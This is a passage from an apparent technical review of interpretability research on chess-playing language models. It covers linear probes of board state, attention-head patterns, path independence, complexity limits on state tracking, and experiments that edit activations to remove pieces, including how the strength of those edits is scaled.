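| SLiCE | 41.2% | 99.95% | 96.6% | 73.5% |
| Mamba-3 | 52.0% | 99.99% | 99.0% | 81.1% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 49.5% | 99.96% | 98.7% | 61.2% |

The smallest transformer gets 95.8% of the individual labels right on human games, but it gets all 75 labels right in only 26.7% of positions. Random games show the differences between the largest networks much more clearly than human games do, although only the positions in the random games are unfamiliar, and every move also occurs somewhere in the training data.

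A stricter measure is the share of games that a network tracks without any errors. The largest Mamba-3 network does this in 99.8% of human games, 89.4% of random games at human length, and 10.8% of full random games. The full random games are on average nearly five times as long as the human ones, so they have many more chances for an error.

Splitting the errors by type changes the ranking of the designs. These are the results for the largest networks on full random games.

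| Design | All 64 squares | Side to move, castling and en passant | Squares and rules together | Both counters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 81.3% | 97.5% | 81.1% | 84.9% |
| SLiCE | 85.0% | 98.3% | 84.6% | 84.8% |
| Mamba-3 | 92.1% | 99.3% | 92.0% | 87.0% |
| Gated DeltaNet | 87.4% | 99.9% | 87.4% | 65.9% |

Gated DeltaNet is the worst of the four on the complete state but second best at locating the pieces. Its low score comes mostly from errors in the counters. Human test games average 69 single moves, so high move numbers were rare in training, and a network's failure to count to 200 is weak evidence of how well it tracks the pieces. Whole-state accuracy can therefore understate how well a network tracks the board, although square accuracy can overstate it.

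The counters also show how inaccurate the independence formula can be. Between single moves 400 and 420, the transformer got 96% of labels right, an average of three errors per position. If errors were independent, about 5% of positions would be fully correct, but only 0.04% were. A network that gets the same few labels wrong nearly every time can have high label accuracy and still get almost no positions fully correct.

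Requiring the rule labels as well as the squares lowers the scores by at most a third of a percentage point. This is weak evidence that castling rights and en passant are easy once a network knows where the pieces are, because "no" is nearly always the right answer. Late in a long random game nobody can castle any more, and few positions allow an en passant capture. These labels have the same weakness as empty squares. A better test would score them only in positions where the answer changes the set of legal moves.

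### Figures that a probe report should give

- Square accuracy, together with the number of wrong squares per board.
- Piece accuracy, and the F1 score for pieces that are not on their starting squares.
- Whole-board accuracy, counted directly.
- The same scores by move number, and on random games as well as human ones.
- The same scores for an untrained copy of the model and for a guess based on the move number alone.
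- Accuracy on castling rights and en passant in positions where they affect the legal moves.
- The layer, token and labels used, and whether the model was frozen when the probe was trained.

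## How the model works out the board from the moves

Linear probes recover very little of the board after the first layer of the PGN model that Karvonen and colleagues studied, and nearly all of it by layer 6. The layers in between must turn a list of moves into a position. This task is simple to describe in chess terms, but researchers know much less about how the network performs it.

### The last move to touch a square

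The contents of a square depend on the last move that started or ended there. If no move has touched the square, it still holds whatever it held at the start of the game. If the last such move started there, the square is empty. If the move ended there, the square holds the piece that moved. Let $B_t(s)$ be the contents of square $s$ after $t$ single moves, and let move $k$ be the last one to touch $s$. Then

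$$B_t(s) = \begin{cases} B_0(s) & \text{if no move has touched } s \\ \text{empty} & \text{if move } k \text{ started on } s \\ B_{k-1}(\text{start}_k) & \text{if move } k \text{ ended on } s \end{cases}$$

where $\text{start}_k$ is the starting square of move $k$. The third case is the difficult one in UCI notation, because the contents of one square depend on the contents of another square at an earlier time.

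Suppose the opening used so far, which ended with f1b5, continues with e5d4 and f3d4. Black's pawn takes White's pawn on d4, and White's knight then takes Black's pawn.

| Last move to touch d4 | Where the piece came from | Contents of d4 |
|---|---|---|
| none | | empty |
| d2d4 | d2, its original square | white pawn |
| e5d4 | e5, and before that e7 | black pawn |
| f3d4 | f3, and before that g1 | white knight |

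An ordinary capture needs no extra rule, since the arriving piece replaces the one that was there. A piece's colour is easier to find than its type. White makes the odd-numbered single moves, so the number of the last move to end on d4 gives the colour of the piece there. To find its type, the model has to trace every move the piece has made, back to the start of the game.

In PGN the last two moves are exd4 and Nxd4. The N shows that a knight moved, but the notation omits its starting square, f3. The model has to work out that this knight, and not the one on b1, made the capture and left f3 empty.

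### Castling, en passant and promotion

After White castles with e1g1, the rule above would keep the rook on h1 instead of moving it to f1, because the text names neither square. A queen or rook can also move from e1 to g1, so a model trained on UCI must track which piece is on e1 to infer the rook's move. Castling kingside changes four squares, which depend on whose turn it is, but PGN's symbol for it, O-O, names none of them.

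The rule also fails for en passant. If Black plays d7d5 and White replies e5d6, the black pawn disappears from d5. The last move to touch d5 was Black's, so the rule would leave a pawn there. The model has to recognize that a pawn has moved diagonally onto an empty square. PGN doesn't distinguish en passant from other captures, since it writes the move as exd6.

Promotion breaks the chain between a piece and its earlier moves. After e7e8q, the pawn from e7 is a queen on e8. If the queen later moves to e5, a model that follows the chain all the way back will find a pawn, so it has to stop at the promotion letter. This may be one reason why the UCI model of Davis and colleagues makes most of its illegal moves right after promotions.

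Karvonen lists all three among the rules that the PGN model learns, so the model must have some way of handling them, at least in common positions.

### How attention could follow a piece

An attention head assigns weights to the current token and the earlier ones, then copies in a weighted mixture of information from their vectors. In the move f3d4, a head at the token f3 could give nearly all its weight to the previous f3, where the move g1f3 ended. If the vector there already records a knight, this single look-up identifies the piece, but an earlier layer must first have traced the piece back to g1.

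If tracing a piece back by one of its moves takes one layer, a 12-layer model can trace it through only about a dozen moves. A faster method doubles the distance with each look-up. The first look-up connects a move to the same piece's previous move, the second reaches two moves back, and the third reaches four. Six look-ups would reach 32 moves back, which is more moves than most pieces make in a game. A transformer could use either method or a mixture. Researchers have to examine the attention heads of trained models to find out which they use.

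### Attention patterns in a UCI model

In *Decoding Chess Mastery*, Davis and Sukthankar (2024) examined the model that Toshniwal and colleagues had trained, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, or 144 heads in all. They ran it on the first 20 tokens (ten single moves) of each of 1,000 Lichess games and averaged each head's attention weights over the games. This gave a 20-by-20 grid for each head, showing how much weight each token gives to each of the others. Four patterns were common among these grids.

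| Pattern | Tokens that receive most of the weight | Heads |
|---|---|---|
| Checkers | earlier starting squares when the model is predicting a starting square, and earlier ending squares when it is predicting an ending square | 3 |
| Big checkers | the complete moves of one player, either the player to move or the opponent | 20 |
| Columns | earlier starting squares in some heads and earlier ending squares in others, whichever kind of square the model is predicting | 7 |
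| Window pane | in the typical example, White's earlier ending squares when the model is predicting White's next one, and all tokens about equally at other times | 7 |

Thirty-two of these 37 heads are in the first seven layers. Some rarer patterns are just as regular. For example, two heads in the first layer give most of their weight to the token exactly four places back, which is the same player's previous starting or ending square.

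To apply the rule for finding a square's contents, the model has to separate starting squares from ending squares to determine whether a piece left or arrived, and one player's moves from the other's to determine whose piece it is. Othello models also have heads that separate the current player's moves from the opponent's, according to *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023). These heads are a plausible source of the "mine" and "yours" labels that linear probes read in those models.

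However, Davis and Sukthankar did not test whether any head helps to compute the board. They say that they set aside the question of world state, and they trained no probes. Averaging over games also hides the kind of look-up that the board seems to require. The averages preserve patterns that depend on a token's place in the sequence, such as "every fourth token". But a head that always attended to the last mention of the current square would put its weight on a different place in each game, so its average would be spread over many places. Three heads in the last layer do have spread-out averages, and Davis and Sukthankar suggest that their weights depend on the chess position. Ten single moves are also too few for most pieces to have moved more than once, so long chains rarely arise.

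### Dependencies between moves in a single game

A method that analyses one game at a time avoids the problem with averages. Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues (2024), in *A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction*, used the attention weights of the last layer to estimate which moves in a game depend on which earlier ones. They treat the weights as total influence, including influence that passes through moves in between:

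$$D^{-1}A = (I-G)^{-1} = I + G + G^2 + \dots$$

Here $A$ is the table of attention weights for one head, and dividing by its diagonal $D$ sets each token's weight on itself to 1. $G$ contains the direct influences, $G^2$ contains those that pass through one intermediate token, and so on for higher powers. Statistical tests on the resulting correlations indicate which pairs of tokens are directly connected. In an Othello example, Black's first move flips a disc that makes Black's second move possible, and the method finds an arrow from the first move to the second.

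Rohekar and colleagues trained models on real games and tested them on sequences of random legal moves. The models were more likely to produce a legal next move when tests on their attention weights showed clearly which moves depended on which. When the models produced illegal moves, the weights did not show a clear pattern of dependencies.

This is a correlation, and an unfamiliar position could plausibly cause both the unclear attention and the illegal move. The arrows also have more than one meaning. In the chess example, one runs from a white move to the black reply it provoked, which reflects how people play as well as what the rules allow. Such a graph can show that the model has connected two moves, but not which piece stands on which square.

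*Understanding How Chess-Playing Language Models Compute Linear Board Representations*, Mei's paper for a 2025 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, proposes an algorithm for how a GPT-2-style transformer trained on PGN games computes the board state. Mei took up the question because earlier researchers had found linear board representations in game-playing models without identifying the mechanisms that produce them.

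### When the prediction takes shape

Davis and Sukthankar also checked how early the UCI model's output takes shape. A transformer normally converts only the last layer's vector into scores for the next token. They applied the same conversion after every layer and compared the scores with the final ones by cosine similarity. Before the first layer, the two sets of scores were almost perpendicular. By layer 9, the median similarity was 92%. In one example, the model's final choice of destination for the bishop on c1 is e3, which already stands out at layer 2.

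The similarity can reach 92% before the model has chosen its move, because the comparison covers all 77 tokens in the vocabulary and most of them make no sense as the next token. Two sets of scores can both be low for those tokens even when different moves score highest. The final first choice typically emerged only in the last three layers.

Davis and Sukthankar used a second measure that gives credit for good alternatives. It takes the $k$ tokens that an early layer ranks highest, adds up their probabilities in the final output, and divides by the total for the final output's top $k$. If an early layer's top square has a final probability of 30%, and the final output's top square has 40%, the score for $k=1$ is 0.75. On this measure, the candidates from earlier layers were often nearly as good as the final ones.

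The model might produce the early candidates without first computing the board. All the test positions are from the first ten single moves, where many replies are so common that a model could learn them directly. In the similar UCI model that Davis and colleagues probed, the board is easiest to read at layers 7 and 8, well after a preference like the one for e3 can appear. Davis and Sukthankar don't settle what the last five layers do, but suggest they may be involved in long-term strategy. These layers might also rule out candidates that are illegal on the board the model has computed.

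### Different moves, same board

The rules of chess make a position's future almost independent of its past. Consider these two games:

| | Moves |
|---|---|
| Game A | e2e3 e7e5 f1c4 b8c6 e3e4 g8f6 |
| Game B | e2e4 e7e5 f1b5 b8c6 b5c4 g8f6 |

Games A and B end with identical boards, but in game A White's pawn takes two moves to reach e4, and in game B the bishop takes two moves to reach c4. If a model represented only the board, its activations at the end of the two games would be identical.

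Davis and colleagues tested a weaker version of this idea on their UCI model. They grouped 200,000 move sequences by the arrangement of pieces they led to and kept the groups of at least ten. For each layer, they computed the average cosine similarity between final activations within a group and subtracted the average for move sequences in general. They used 1,000 random resamples to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance.

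The January 2026 preprint by Davis and colleagues gives the results for every layer. Cohen's $d$ is the difference divided by the standard deviation of similarities among random pairs.

| Layer | Extra similarity for the same board | Cohen's $d$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0.24 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 0.29 | 1.0 |
| 6 | 0.49 | 3.6 |
| 9 | 0.60 | 7.0 |
| 12 | 0.70 | 7.6 |

The difference was statistically significant at every layer and grew with depth. From layer 3 to layer 12, the extra similarity rose 2.4-fold, but $d$ rose more than sevenfold because the spread of similarities among random pairs also fell to about a third.

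Davis and colleagues conclude that the model's residual stream is path independent, meaning that it depends on the board and not on the moves that led to it. The test doesn't establish that much. Two vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.95 would count as very similar, yet the part of one that is perpendicular to the other would still have 31% of that vector's length. That part could contain information about the earlier moves, or a difference in how the two vectors represent a single square. The published figures also give only the extra similarity, so they don't show how close to identical the vectors are.

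The comparison with random pairs is a weak test as well. Two random sequences usually differ in length, opening and last move, while sequences that reach the same board tend to share most of their moves, as when e2e4 and g1f3 are played in the opposite order. A model that tracked only which moves had occurred, and not the pieces, would also produce similar activations for sequences that reach the same board. Pairs like games A and B would be a better test, especially alongside pairs of equal length whose boards differ by one piece.

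We would expect any good predictor to show this rise with depth too. People tend to play the same moves from the same position, so the last layers need similar activations to give similar predictions. The middle layers are therefore more informative than the top one, and the extra similarity of 0.49 at layer 6 is harder to explain by similar predictions.

A model of human play might not benefit from complete path independence, where its representation of a position doesn't depend on the moves that led to it. Earlier moves can reveal how strong the players are, which helps to predict the next move. They also determine castling rights, which the arrangement of pieces doesn't show. A model could represent the board exactly and also keep this other information.

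### What a fixed number of layers cannot do

A transformer uses the same number of layers for a game of ten moves as for one of a thousand. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* (Merrill, Petty and Sabharwal, 2024) analyses what this means for exact tracking, using two classes of problems. TC⁰ contains problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve if the number of gates grows only polynomially with the input length and some gates can check whether at least $k$ of their inputs are on. NC¹ also allows the depth to grow with the logarithm of the input length. Earlier work had shown that transformers with realistic limits on numerical precision can solve only problems in TC⁰.

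One of the hardest problems in NC¹ is to follow five objects through a long series of swaps. Merrill and colleagues show that UCI chess contains this problem. They put a black rook on a8 and black queens on b8, c8, d8 and e8, and they translate each swap into a fixed series of moves. To exchange the pieces on a8 and c8, Black plays

a8a7, c8c6, a7c7, c6a6, c7c8, a6a8,

while a white piece steps back and forth between a1 and b1. A rook and a queen can both make any of these moves, so the text gives no hint of which piece is where. After thousands of swaps, anyone who can say whether the rook is back on a8 has solved the swapping problem.

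Therefore, if TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, as complexity theorists widely believe, no fixed-depth transformer can exactly track every UCI game of every length. The same limit applies to common state-space models, which carry a memory from token to token, but not to traditional recurrent networks.

The proof has little bearing on games of ordinary length, because it needs sequences that can grow without bound and it ignores draws. The swapping moves include no captures or pawn moves, so under the 75-move rule a real game would end after 150 single moves, enough for only 12 swaps. For any fixed limit on length, a transformer with enough layers can follow every piece, and with the doubling method the number of layers needed grows slowly as the limit rises. The result also concerns the worst case, and ordinary games may need few layers. In *Chess-World-Model*, performance on human games largely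 levelled off at four layers and about 18 million parameters.

Merrill and colleagues note that the proof holds for moves written as a starting and an ending square, and that standard notation may make tracking easier. The proof relies on moves that don't identify the piece, but in PGN the first move of the swap would be written Ra7 or Qa7, with a letter for the rook or queen.

A solution that fits into a fixed number of layers may still be hard to learn. Merrill and colleagues trained networks on three tasks that involved combining a long series of operations, each drawn from 60 possibilities. On two of the tasks, transformers needed more layers as the sequences got longer, even though fixed-depth circuits can solve one of those two. A single-layer recurrent network handled all three tasks at every length tested.

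If chess models have the same difficulty, their errors should cluster on pieces that have moved many times, and the effect should be stronger in UCI than in PGN. Researchers could check this by sorting a probe's errors by the number of moves each piece has made.

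## Removing a piece from the model's internal board

To test whether the model uses the board that the probe reads, Karvonen removed a piece from the activations and left the input moves unchanged. If the model uses that board to choose its moves, it should stop moving the missing piece and treat its square as empty.

### The procedure

The experiment goes through these steps for each test position:

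1. Give the model a prefix that ends at the full stop before one of White's moves, and take its most probable character at each step until the move is complete.
2. Find the piece that makes this move and the square it stands on. Skip the position if the move is illegal or the piece is a king.
3. Remove the piece from a copy of the real board. The copy is the target board.
4. Take the probe's vector of 512 weights for that piece on that square, and divide it by its length.
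5. Run the model on the same prefix again, and subtract a multiple of this vector from the residual stream after each chosen layer.
6. Sample five moves from the edited model and check whether each is legal on the target board. Do the same with the unedited model for comparison.

If $x$ is the residual-stream vector, $p$ the probe's vector and $s$ the scale, the edit is

$$x' = x - s\,\frac{p}{\lVert p \rVert}.$$

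In Karvonen's example, the model's most probable move is a white pawn from c2 to c3. The edit subtracts the c2 probe's "my pawn" vector. The prefix is unchanged, so replaying it still leaves a pawn on c2. On the target board, c3 is no longer a legal move, but White's queen on d3 can now move to c2, which the pawn had occupied.

The test needs to remove a piece that the model is about to move. Karvonen explains in the blog post *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* that removing a random piece would leave most legal moves legal, and the model probably would not have moved that piece anyway. An edit that did nothing would then score almost as well as a perfect one.

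The published code, *chess_llm_interpretability*, tests the edit only on White's turns, and only the first 30 in each game. It subtracts the vector at every token of the prefix, not just the last one. This helps because attention heads in later layers could otherwise copy information about the deleted piece from earlier tokens, but it also makes the edit less precise. If the deleted piece is a knight that reached f3 on move 10, the edit also subtracts "my knight on f3" from the activations for moves 1 to 9, when no knight was there. If the model represents pieces as mine and yours, "my knight" would even mean a black knight at the tokens before Black's moves.

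### Results on 5,000 positions

Karvonen tested 5,000 positions, which gives 25,000 sampled moves for each row of the table.

| Model | Edit | Legal on the target board | Legal on the original board |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 layers | none | 40.5% | 99.9% |
| 16 layers | piece removed | 92.0% | 85.4% |
| 8 layers | none | 41.0% | 99.8% |
| 8 layers | piece removed | 90.4% | 81.8% |

The edit cut the share of moves that are illegal on the target board from 59.5% to 8.0% in the 16-layer model and from 59.0% to 9.6% in the 8-layer model.

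The baseline is only about 41%, even though the model hardly ever makes an illegal move, because the experiment deletes the piece that the model's most likely move uses. The unedited model typically fails by moving that piece, which is missing from the target board. The remaining 41% are mostly moves by other pieces, which are usually legal with or without the deleted one.

Deleting a piece can also make other moves illegal by exposing White's king, but this should be rare because the experiment deletes only pieces that have a legal move, and few pieces that shield their king have one. The code is supposed to skip positions where the deletion leaves White without a legal move, but it checks the original board by mistake, so any such position stays in the test and counts as a failure.

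Karvonen calls an edit successful if all five moves are legal on the target board, but the results in the table are for individual moves. For the 16-layer model, the share of positions where all five moves were legal could be as low as 60%, if every failing position had just one illegal move, or as high as 92%, if all five moves were illegal in every failing position.

Even with the best version of the edit, the model makes far more illegal moves than in ordinary play. Karvonen doesn't claim to know why. The method may be too primitive, or the model's internal board may be poor. The edited model also receives conflicting information, because the layers before the edit have already processed a prefix in which the deleted piece is never captured.

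### Does the edit only suppress one piece's moves?

The rise to 92.0% could occur without any internal board if the vector just makes the model less likely to move the c2 pawn. If an edit removed all probability from that pawn's moves and shared it among the other moves in proportion, nearly every sampled move would be legal on the target board. Legality on the target board therefore can't show whether the edit changed an internal board or only suppressed the pawn's moves.

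The share of moves that are legal on the original board can show whether the model treats the c2 pawn as gone or only avoids moving it. A model that only avoided moving the pawn would keep making moves that are legal with the pawn in place, so its score would stay near 99.9%. Removing the pawn from the model's internal board lowered the score to 85.4%. Karvonen attributes the fall to moves into squares that are occupied on the original board, such as the queen's move from d3 to c2.

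The code checks each sampled move on both boards, with and without the piece. Moves that are legal on both boards count equally towards both scores, so the difference between 92.0% and 85.4% must come from moves that are legal on only one. At least 6.6% of the edited model's moves were therefore legal only with the piece gone. For the 8-layer model, the minimum is 8.6%.

The true share could be higher, because some of the edited model's moves may be legal only on the original board. Most of these would be moves by the deleted piece that the edit failed to prevent. The published scores fit anything between the two extremes below.

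| Sampled moves | 16 layers, lowest | 16 layers, highest | 8 layers, lowest | 8 layers, highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal only on the target board | 6.6% | 14.6% | 8.6% | 18.2% |
| Legal only on the original board | 0% | 8.0% | 0% | 9.6% |
| Legal on neither | 8.0% | 0% | 9.6% | 0% |
| Legal on both | 85.4% | 77.4% | 81.8% | 72.2% |

The 85.4% figure doesn't distinguish between moves that depend on the square being empty, moves that are invalid on both boards, and, indirectly, moves by a piece that the edit didn't fully remove. Counting the moves in each row would separate them, and the code already does both of the necessary checks.

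General damage to the model probably does not explain the moves that are legal only on the target board. An edit that blurred the whole board would cause some illegal moves onto c2, but White usually has around a dozen other pieces at this stage of a game, and a damaged model should also try to move onto their squares. Moves that are legal on neither board make up at most 8.0% of the total, while at least 6.6% are legal only because one particular piece has gone. General damage would be unlikely to produce errors so concentrated on one piece, although the vacated square might be unusually attractive. Karvonen reports no control edit, such as subtracting a random vector of the same length, which would measure the damage directly.

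Not all of these moves land on the vacated square, since a queen, rook or bishop can pass over it. Deleting a piece can also change how a move must be written in PGN. In the opening used earlier, White's knights on b1 and f3 can both reach d2 on the fourth move, so White has to write Nbd2 or Nfd2. If the experiment deletes the knight on b1, plain Nd2 becomes correct for the other knight. The code counts Nd2 as illegal on the original board, where it's ambiguous, and as legal on the target board. Predicting Nd2 is still evidence against mere suppression, since leaving out the letter makes sense only if the b1 knight is gone.

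### Which layers to edit

Karvonen got the best results by editing several layers at once. For the 8-layer model, the best setting was layers 4 to 7 with a scale of 1.5. For the 16-layer model, it was every second layer from 5 to 13 with a scale of 2.0. The layer numbering appears to start at zero, so layers 4 to 7 would be the last four of eight. Karvonen didn't search the possible settings exhaustively.

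The scale has to be larger when the edit applies to only one layer. Each edit stays in the residual stream, so edits at successive layers add up. If the vectors for four layers all pointed the same way, four edits with a scale of 1.5 would shift the final vector by a distance of 6.

Karvonen also edited the 8-layer model one layer at a time. The next table shows the results beside the probes' square accuracy, with layers numbered from one. The accuracies are the expected values in the repository's test suite for a shortened training run, and are a little below what fully trained probes reach.

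| Layer | Probe's square accuracy | Legal on the target board after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.5% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 74.6% | 23.0% |
| 3 | 76.8% | 47.6% |
| 4 | 80.3% | 73.4% |
| 5 | 86.3% | 85.5% |
| 6 | 98.1% | 77.2% |
| 7 | 97.8% | 56.8% |
| 8 | 96.1% | 42.5% |

The best single-layer edit reaches 85.5%, compared with 90.4% for editing several layers. The paper labels this layer 5 in its table but layer 4 in the caption. These are almost certainly the same layer, with the caption counting from zero as the code does.

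Editing layer 1 is much worse than not editing. The probe there is no better than one on an untrained network, so its vector for a pawn on c2 probably reflects little more than how far the game has gone. Subtracting a large multiple of that vector disturbs the model without removing the pawn, and over 90% of the moves it then makes are illegal on the target board.

Editing layer 8 has almost no effect on the score, which is 42.5% with the edit and 41.0% without it. The probe is accurate at this layer, but no later layer can use the changed board. After layer 8, the model only rescales the vector and converts it into scores for the 32 characters. Apart from the rescaling, subtracting a fixed vector shifts each character's score by an amount that doesn't depend on the position.

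*MetaOthello* (2026), a study of transformers trained on several versions of Othello, found a similar limit with a different edit. The edit rotated the residual stream to switch a model from one version of the game to another. It worked throughout the game when applied after any of layers 1 to 7. When applied after layer 8, the last layer, it worked well for the first prediction but became less effective as the game went on. *MetaOthello*'s explanation is that an edit this late only translates the output and can't redirect the computation that produced it.

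The result for layer 8 also weakens the simplest version of the suppression theory. In PGN, every move by a pawn on c2 begins with the letter c: c3, c4, or a capture such as cxd3. An edit could suppress all of them by lowering the score of that one letter. If the probe's vector did this directly, the edit should work as well at layer 8 as at any other layer. But it works best when three layers remain, which suggests that those layers process the change before it affects the move.

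It is harder to explain why the edit works better at layer 5 than at layer 6, where the probe is far more accurate. Layer 6 may use the position to prepare moves, so that an edit after it comes too late for part of the computation. If so, the position must already be in the activations at layer 5, even though the probe there gets nearly nine squares wrong per board. The pieces that the model is about to move may be easier to find at that layer than the average piece, but Karvonen doesn't report probe accuracy for them separately.

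The scale may also affect the comparison between layers, because the best scale could differ from layer to layer and the paper doesn't list the scales used for the single-layer results. Karvonen warns that a single-layer edit is very sensitive to the choice of layer, and considers editing several layers more robust for that reason.

### Choosing the scale

If the scale is too small, the edited model makes the same illegal moves as before, and if it is too large, the model writes random characters instead of moves. Karvonen's best results came from one fixed scale for all positions, although the strength of the pawn's representation may vary from position to position.

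An alternative is to choose the scale separately each time, so that the probe's score for the deleted piece always ends up at the same value. Let $A$ be the activation vector, $P$ the probe's vector for the piece, and $V$ the vector that the edit subtracts. After the edit, the probe's score is

$$t = (A - sV)\cdot P = A\cdot P - s\,(V\cdot P),$$

and solving for the scale gives

$$s = \frac{A\cdot P - t}{V\cdot P}.$$

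Suppose the probe's score for a pawn on c2 is 6, its vector $P$ has length 4, and $V$ is $P$ divided by its length, so $V\cdot P = 4$. Lowering the score to a target of −10 requires a scale of $(6+10)/4 = 4$. If the score were 12, a fixed scale of 4 would lower it only to −4, while the formula would give a scale of 5.5.

Lowering the probe's score to a target of −10 worked well, but it was consistently one or two percentage points worse than using a fixed scale, which lowers the score by the same amount each time. The probe's score is evidently an imperfect guide to how much of the vector to remove.

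Karvonen also picked the best of several scales for each position after seeing the results, and reached about 98% legal moves. The aim was to estimate an upper bound, since choosing the scale this way requires knowing which moves are legal on the target board.

Part of the improvement may be due to luck in sampling. If the scale made no difference and every edited move had a 92% chance of being legal, drawing two sets of five moves and keeping the better one would still give an average of almost 98%. If Karvonen's figure is based on sampled moves, as the main results are, it is weak evidence that a better choice of scale would help. The code also records the edited model's single most probable move at each scale, and comparing those moves would avoid this problem.

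Karvonen also tried two more elaborate edits on the chess model, but plain subtraction worked better than both. One used gradient descent, as Li and colleagues had done with Othello-GPT, to adjust the activations in small steps until the probe gave the desired label. The other was based on vector projection.

Subtraction lowers the score for a pawn on c2 without raising the score for "empty". *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model* reports that adding the "empty" vector to raise that score lowered the success rate. This setting is worth checking when repeating the experiment, because the published script sets the weight of the "empty" vector to zero but never passes that value to the function that performs the edit. The function therefore uses its default of one, while the name of the results file still gives the weight as zero.

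### Other pieces become less distinct

Karvonen plotted the probe's scores for white pawns as heat maps before and after the edit. The pawn on c2 disappears, as intended, but the other white pawns also become much less distinct. Karvonen calls the edit fairly crude, even when it succeeds.

Only the change in the model's moves can show that the edit worked. The c2 pawn could disappear from the probe's output even if the model didn't use the probe's direction for anything, because subtracting a vector from the activations always lowers the score of a probe that uses that vector at the same layer.

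Some blurring is also to be expected from the arithmetic. The edit lowers the score for a pawn on b2 by

$$s\,\frac{p_{c2}\cdot p_{b2}}{\lVert p_{c2}\rVert},$$

which is zero only if the two probe vectors are perpendicular. If they have the same length and a cosine similarity of 0.3, the b2 pawn loses 30% as much as the c2 pawn. The probe has 832 vectors at each layer for White's turns, and at most 512 vectors of 512 numbers can all be perpendicular to one another. Some of them must overlap, and pawns on neighbouring squares are plausible candidates because they so often stand there together.

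This overlap may come more from the probe than from the model. A probe learns the weights that best predict its labels, so its vector for c2 can include directions that only correlate with a pawn there, such as those indicating that the game is still in its opening. Subtracting the vector removes those directions too. The heat map doesn't show how much of the blurring affects the model's play, but any that does could account for some of the 8% of moves that are still illegal on the target board.

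## Setting the strength of an edit and checking it against controls

Karvonen scored an edit by sampling five moves from the edited model, so each position's score depends partly on chance. Davis and colleagues avoided sampling by adding up the model's output probabilities. They also compared probe edits with equally strong edits in other directions, a control that Karvonen's experiment lacks.

### Legal move probability mass

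At any point in a game, only some of the tokens in the vocabulary can belong to a legal move. Legal move probability mass (LMPM) is the total probability that the model gives to those tokens:

$$\text{LMPM}(B) = \sum_{v \in G_B} y_v,$$

where $y_v$ is the probability of token $v$, and $G_B$ is the set of tokens that can belong to a legal move on board $B$. The researcher chooses $B$, so the same output has one score on the real board and another on the target board.

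Take the opening used earlier, after Black's h7h6, and suppose an edit removes White's bishop from f1. The probabilities in this example are invented.

| Starting square | Before the edit | After the edit | Legal on the real board | Legal on the target board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.50 | 0.04 | yes | no |
| d4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | yes | yes |
| b1 | 0.12 | 0.26 | yes | yes |
| c2 | 0.07 | 0.14 | yes | yes |
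| e4 | 0.01 | 0.06 | no | no |

Before the edit, the LMPM is 0.99 on the real board and 0.49 on the target board. The edit raises the LMPM on the target board to 0.90.

A high LMPM doesn't show that the model treats the piece as gone, and neither does legality on the target board in Karvonen's test. An edit that only suppressed the bishop's moves could score 0.49/0.50 = 0.98, which is better than the edit in the table. LMPM also covers only one token, the starting square. The model can still output an illegal ending square after a legal starting square, so LMPM isn't directly comparable with Karvonen's figures for whole moves.

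### Scaling the edit

In *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis and Sukthankar set the length of an edit by the rule

$$x' = x + \eta\,\frac{u}{\lVert u\rVert}\,\lVert\text{LayerNorm}(x)\rVert,$$

where $x$ is the residual-stream vector and $u$ is the direction of the edit. To delete a piece, the edit subtracts the probe's vector at unit length, as Karvonen's does, but the last factor then stretches it to the length of the normalized activation. The strength $\eta$ is then a fraction of that length.

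Before a layer processes a vector, LayerNorm shifts and rescales the vector's numbers so that their mean is 0 and their average square is 1, then multiplies each by a learned weight. Without the learned weights, a normalized vector of 768 numbers always has a length of $\sqrt{768} \approx 27.7$, so a strength of 0.5 gives an edit of length 13.9 at every token. Only the learned weights make the length vary, so the rule is closer to Karvonen's fixed scale than it looks.

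The edit changes the vector before normalization, when its length can be much greater than 27.7. An edit of length 13.9 is about 14% of the vector's length if the vector has length 100, but almost half if it has length 30. The same $\eta$ can therefore have a much stronger effect at one token or layer than at another.

### The best strength at each move

Davis and Sukthankar used 500 games to look for the best edit strength. At each token, they used a probe edit to remove the piece that the model was about to move, then computed the LMPM on the target board. They tried strengths from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 and averaged the results for each of the first 25 moves.

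Apart from the first move, a suitable strength such as 0.3 gave a mean LMPM of about 92%. The workable range was narrow, and its centre fell as the game went on, roughly as

$$H(x) = 0.3 + 0.7e^{-x},$$

where $x$ is the move number. The next table gives the strength for three moves, and the length of the edit if the learned LayerNorm weights are left out.

| Move | Strength | Length of the edit |
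|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 15.4 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 9.3 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 8.3 |

From the fourth move on, the formula stays within 0.02 of 0.30, which is less than half a step in the search. The first move is an exception because it needs a stronger edit and too much strength does little harm there. The evidence for an exponential curve therefore comes mostly from the second and third moves, where the formula gives 0.39 and 0.33. A simpler rule of using about 0.3 after the first few moves would fit nearly as well.

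Davis and Sukthankar suggest that the best strength falls because each new token adds proportionally less to the residual stream than the ones before it. They also suggest that the range narrows because the activations hold finer detail later in a game, which a strong edit can overwrite. The scaling rule could also cause the fall, since the first vectors in a transformer are often unusually long before normalization, and a longer vector needs a longer edit. Measuring $\eta$ relative to the length of the unnormalized vector would show whether vector length alone explains the fall.

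The journal article by Davis and colleagues uses a strength of 0.5 throughout instead of the formula. It reports nonsense output only at much higher values, such as those over 5, which suggests a much wider usable range than the earlier summary does. The article's edits fall between about the second and ninth moves, where the formula would give at most 0.39, so some may be too strong.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* allows much more freedom in choosing the strength. Lee and colleagues edited 1,000 Othello positions, sometimes changing several discs at once. For each position, they tried every combination of ten strengths per changed disc. The errors were close to zero for both linear and tensor product probes. If these results come from the best combination for each position, they estimate how well an edit can work when the strength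 is chosen using the right answer. An edit whose strength is fixed in advance would probably do worse.

### Random vectors and patched activations

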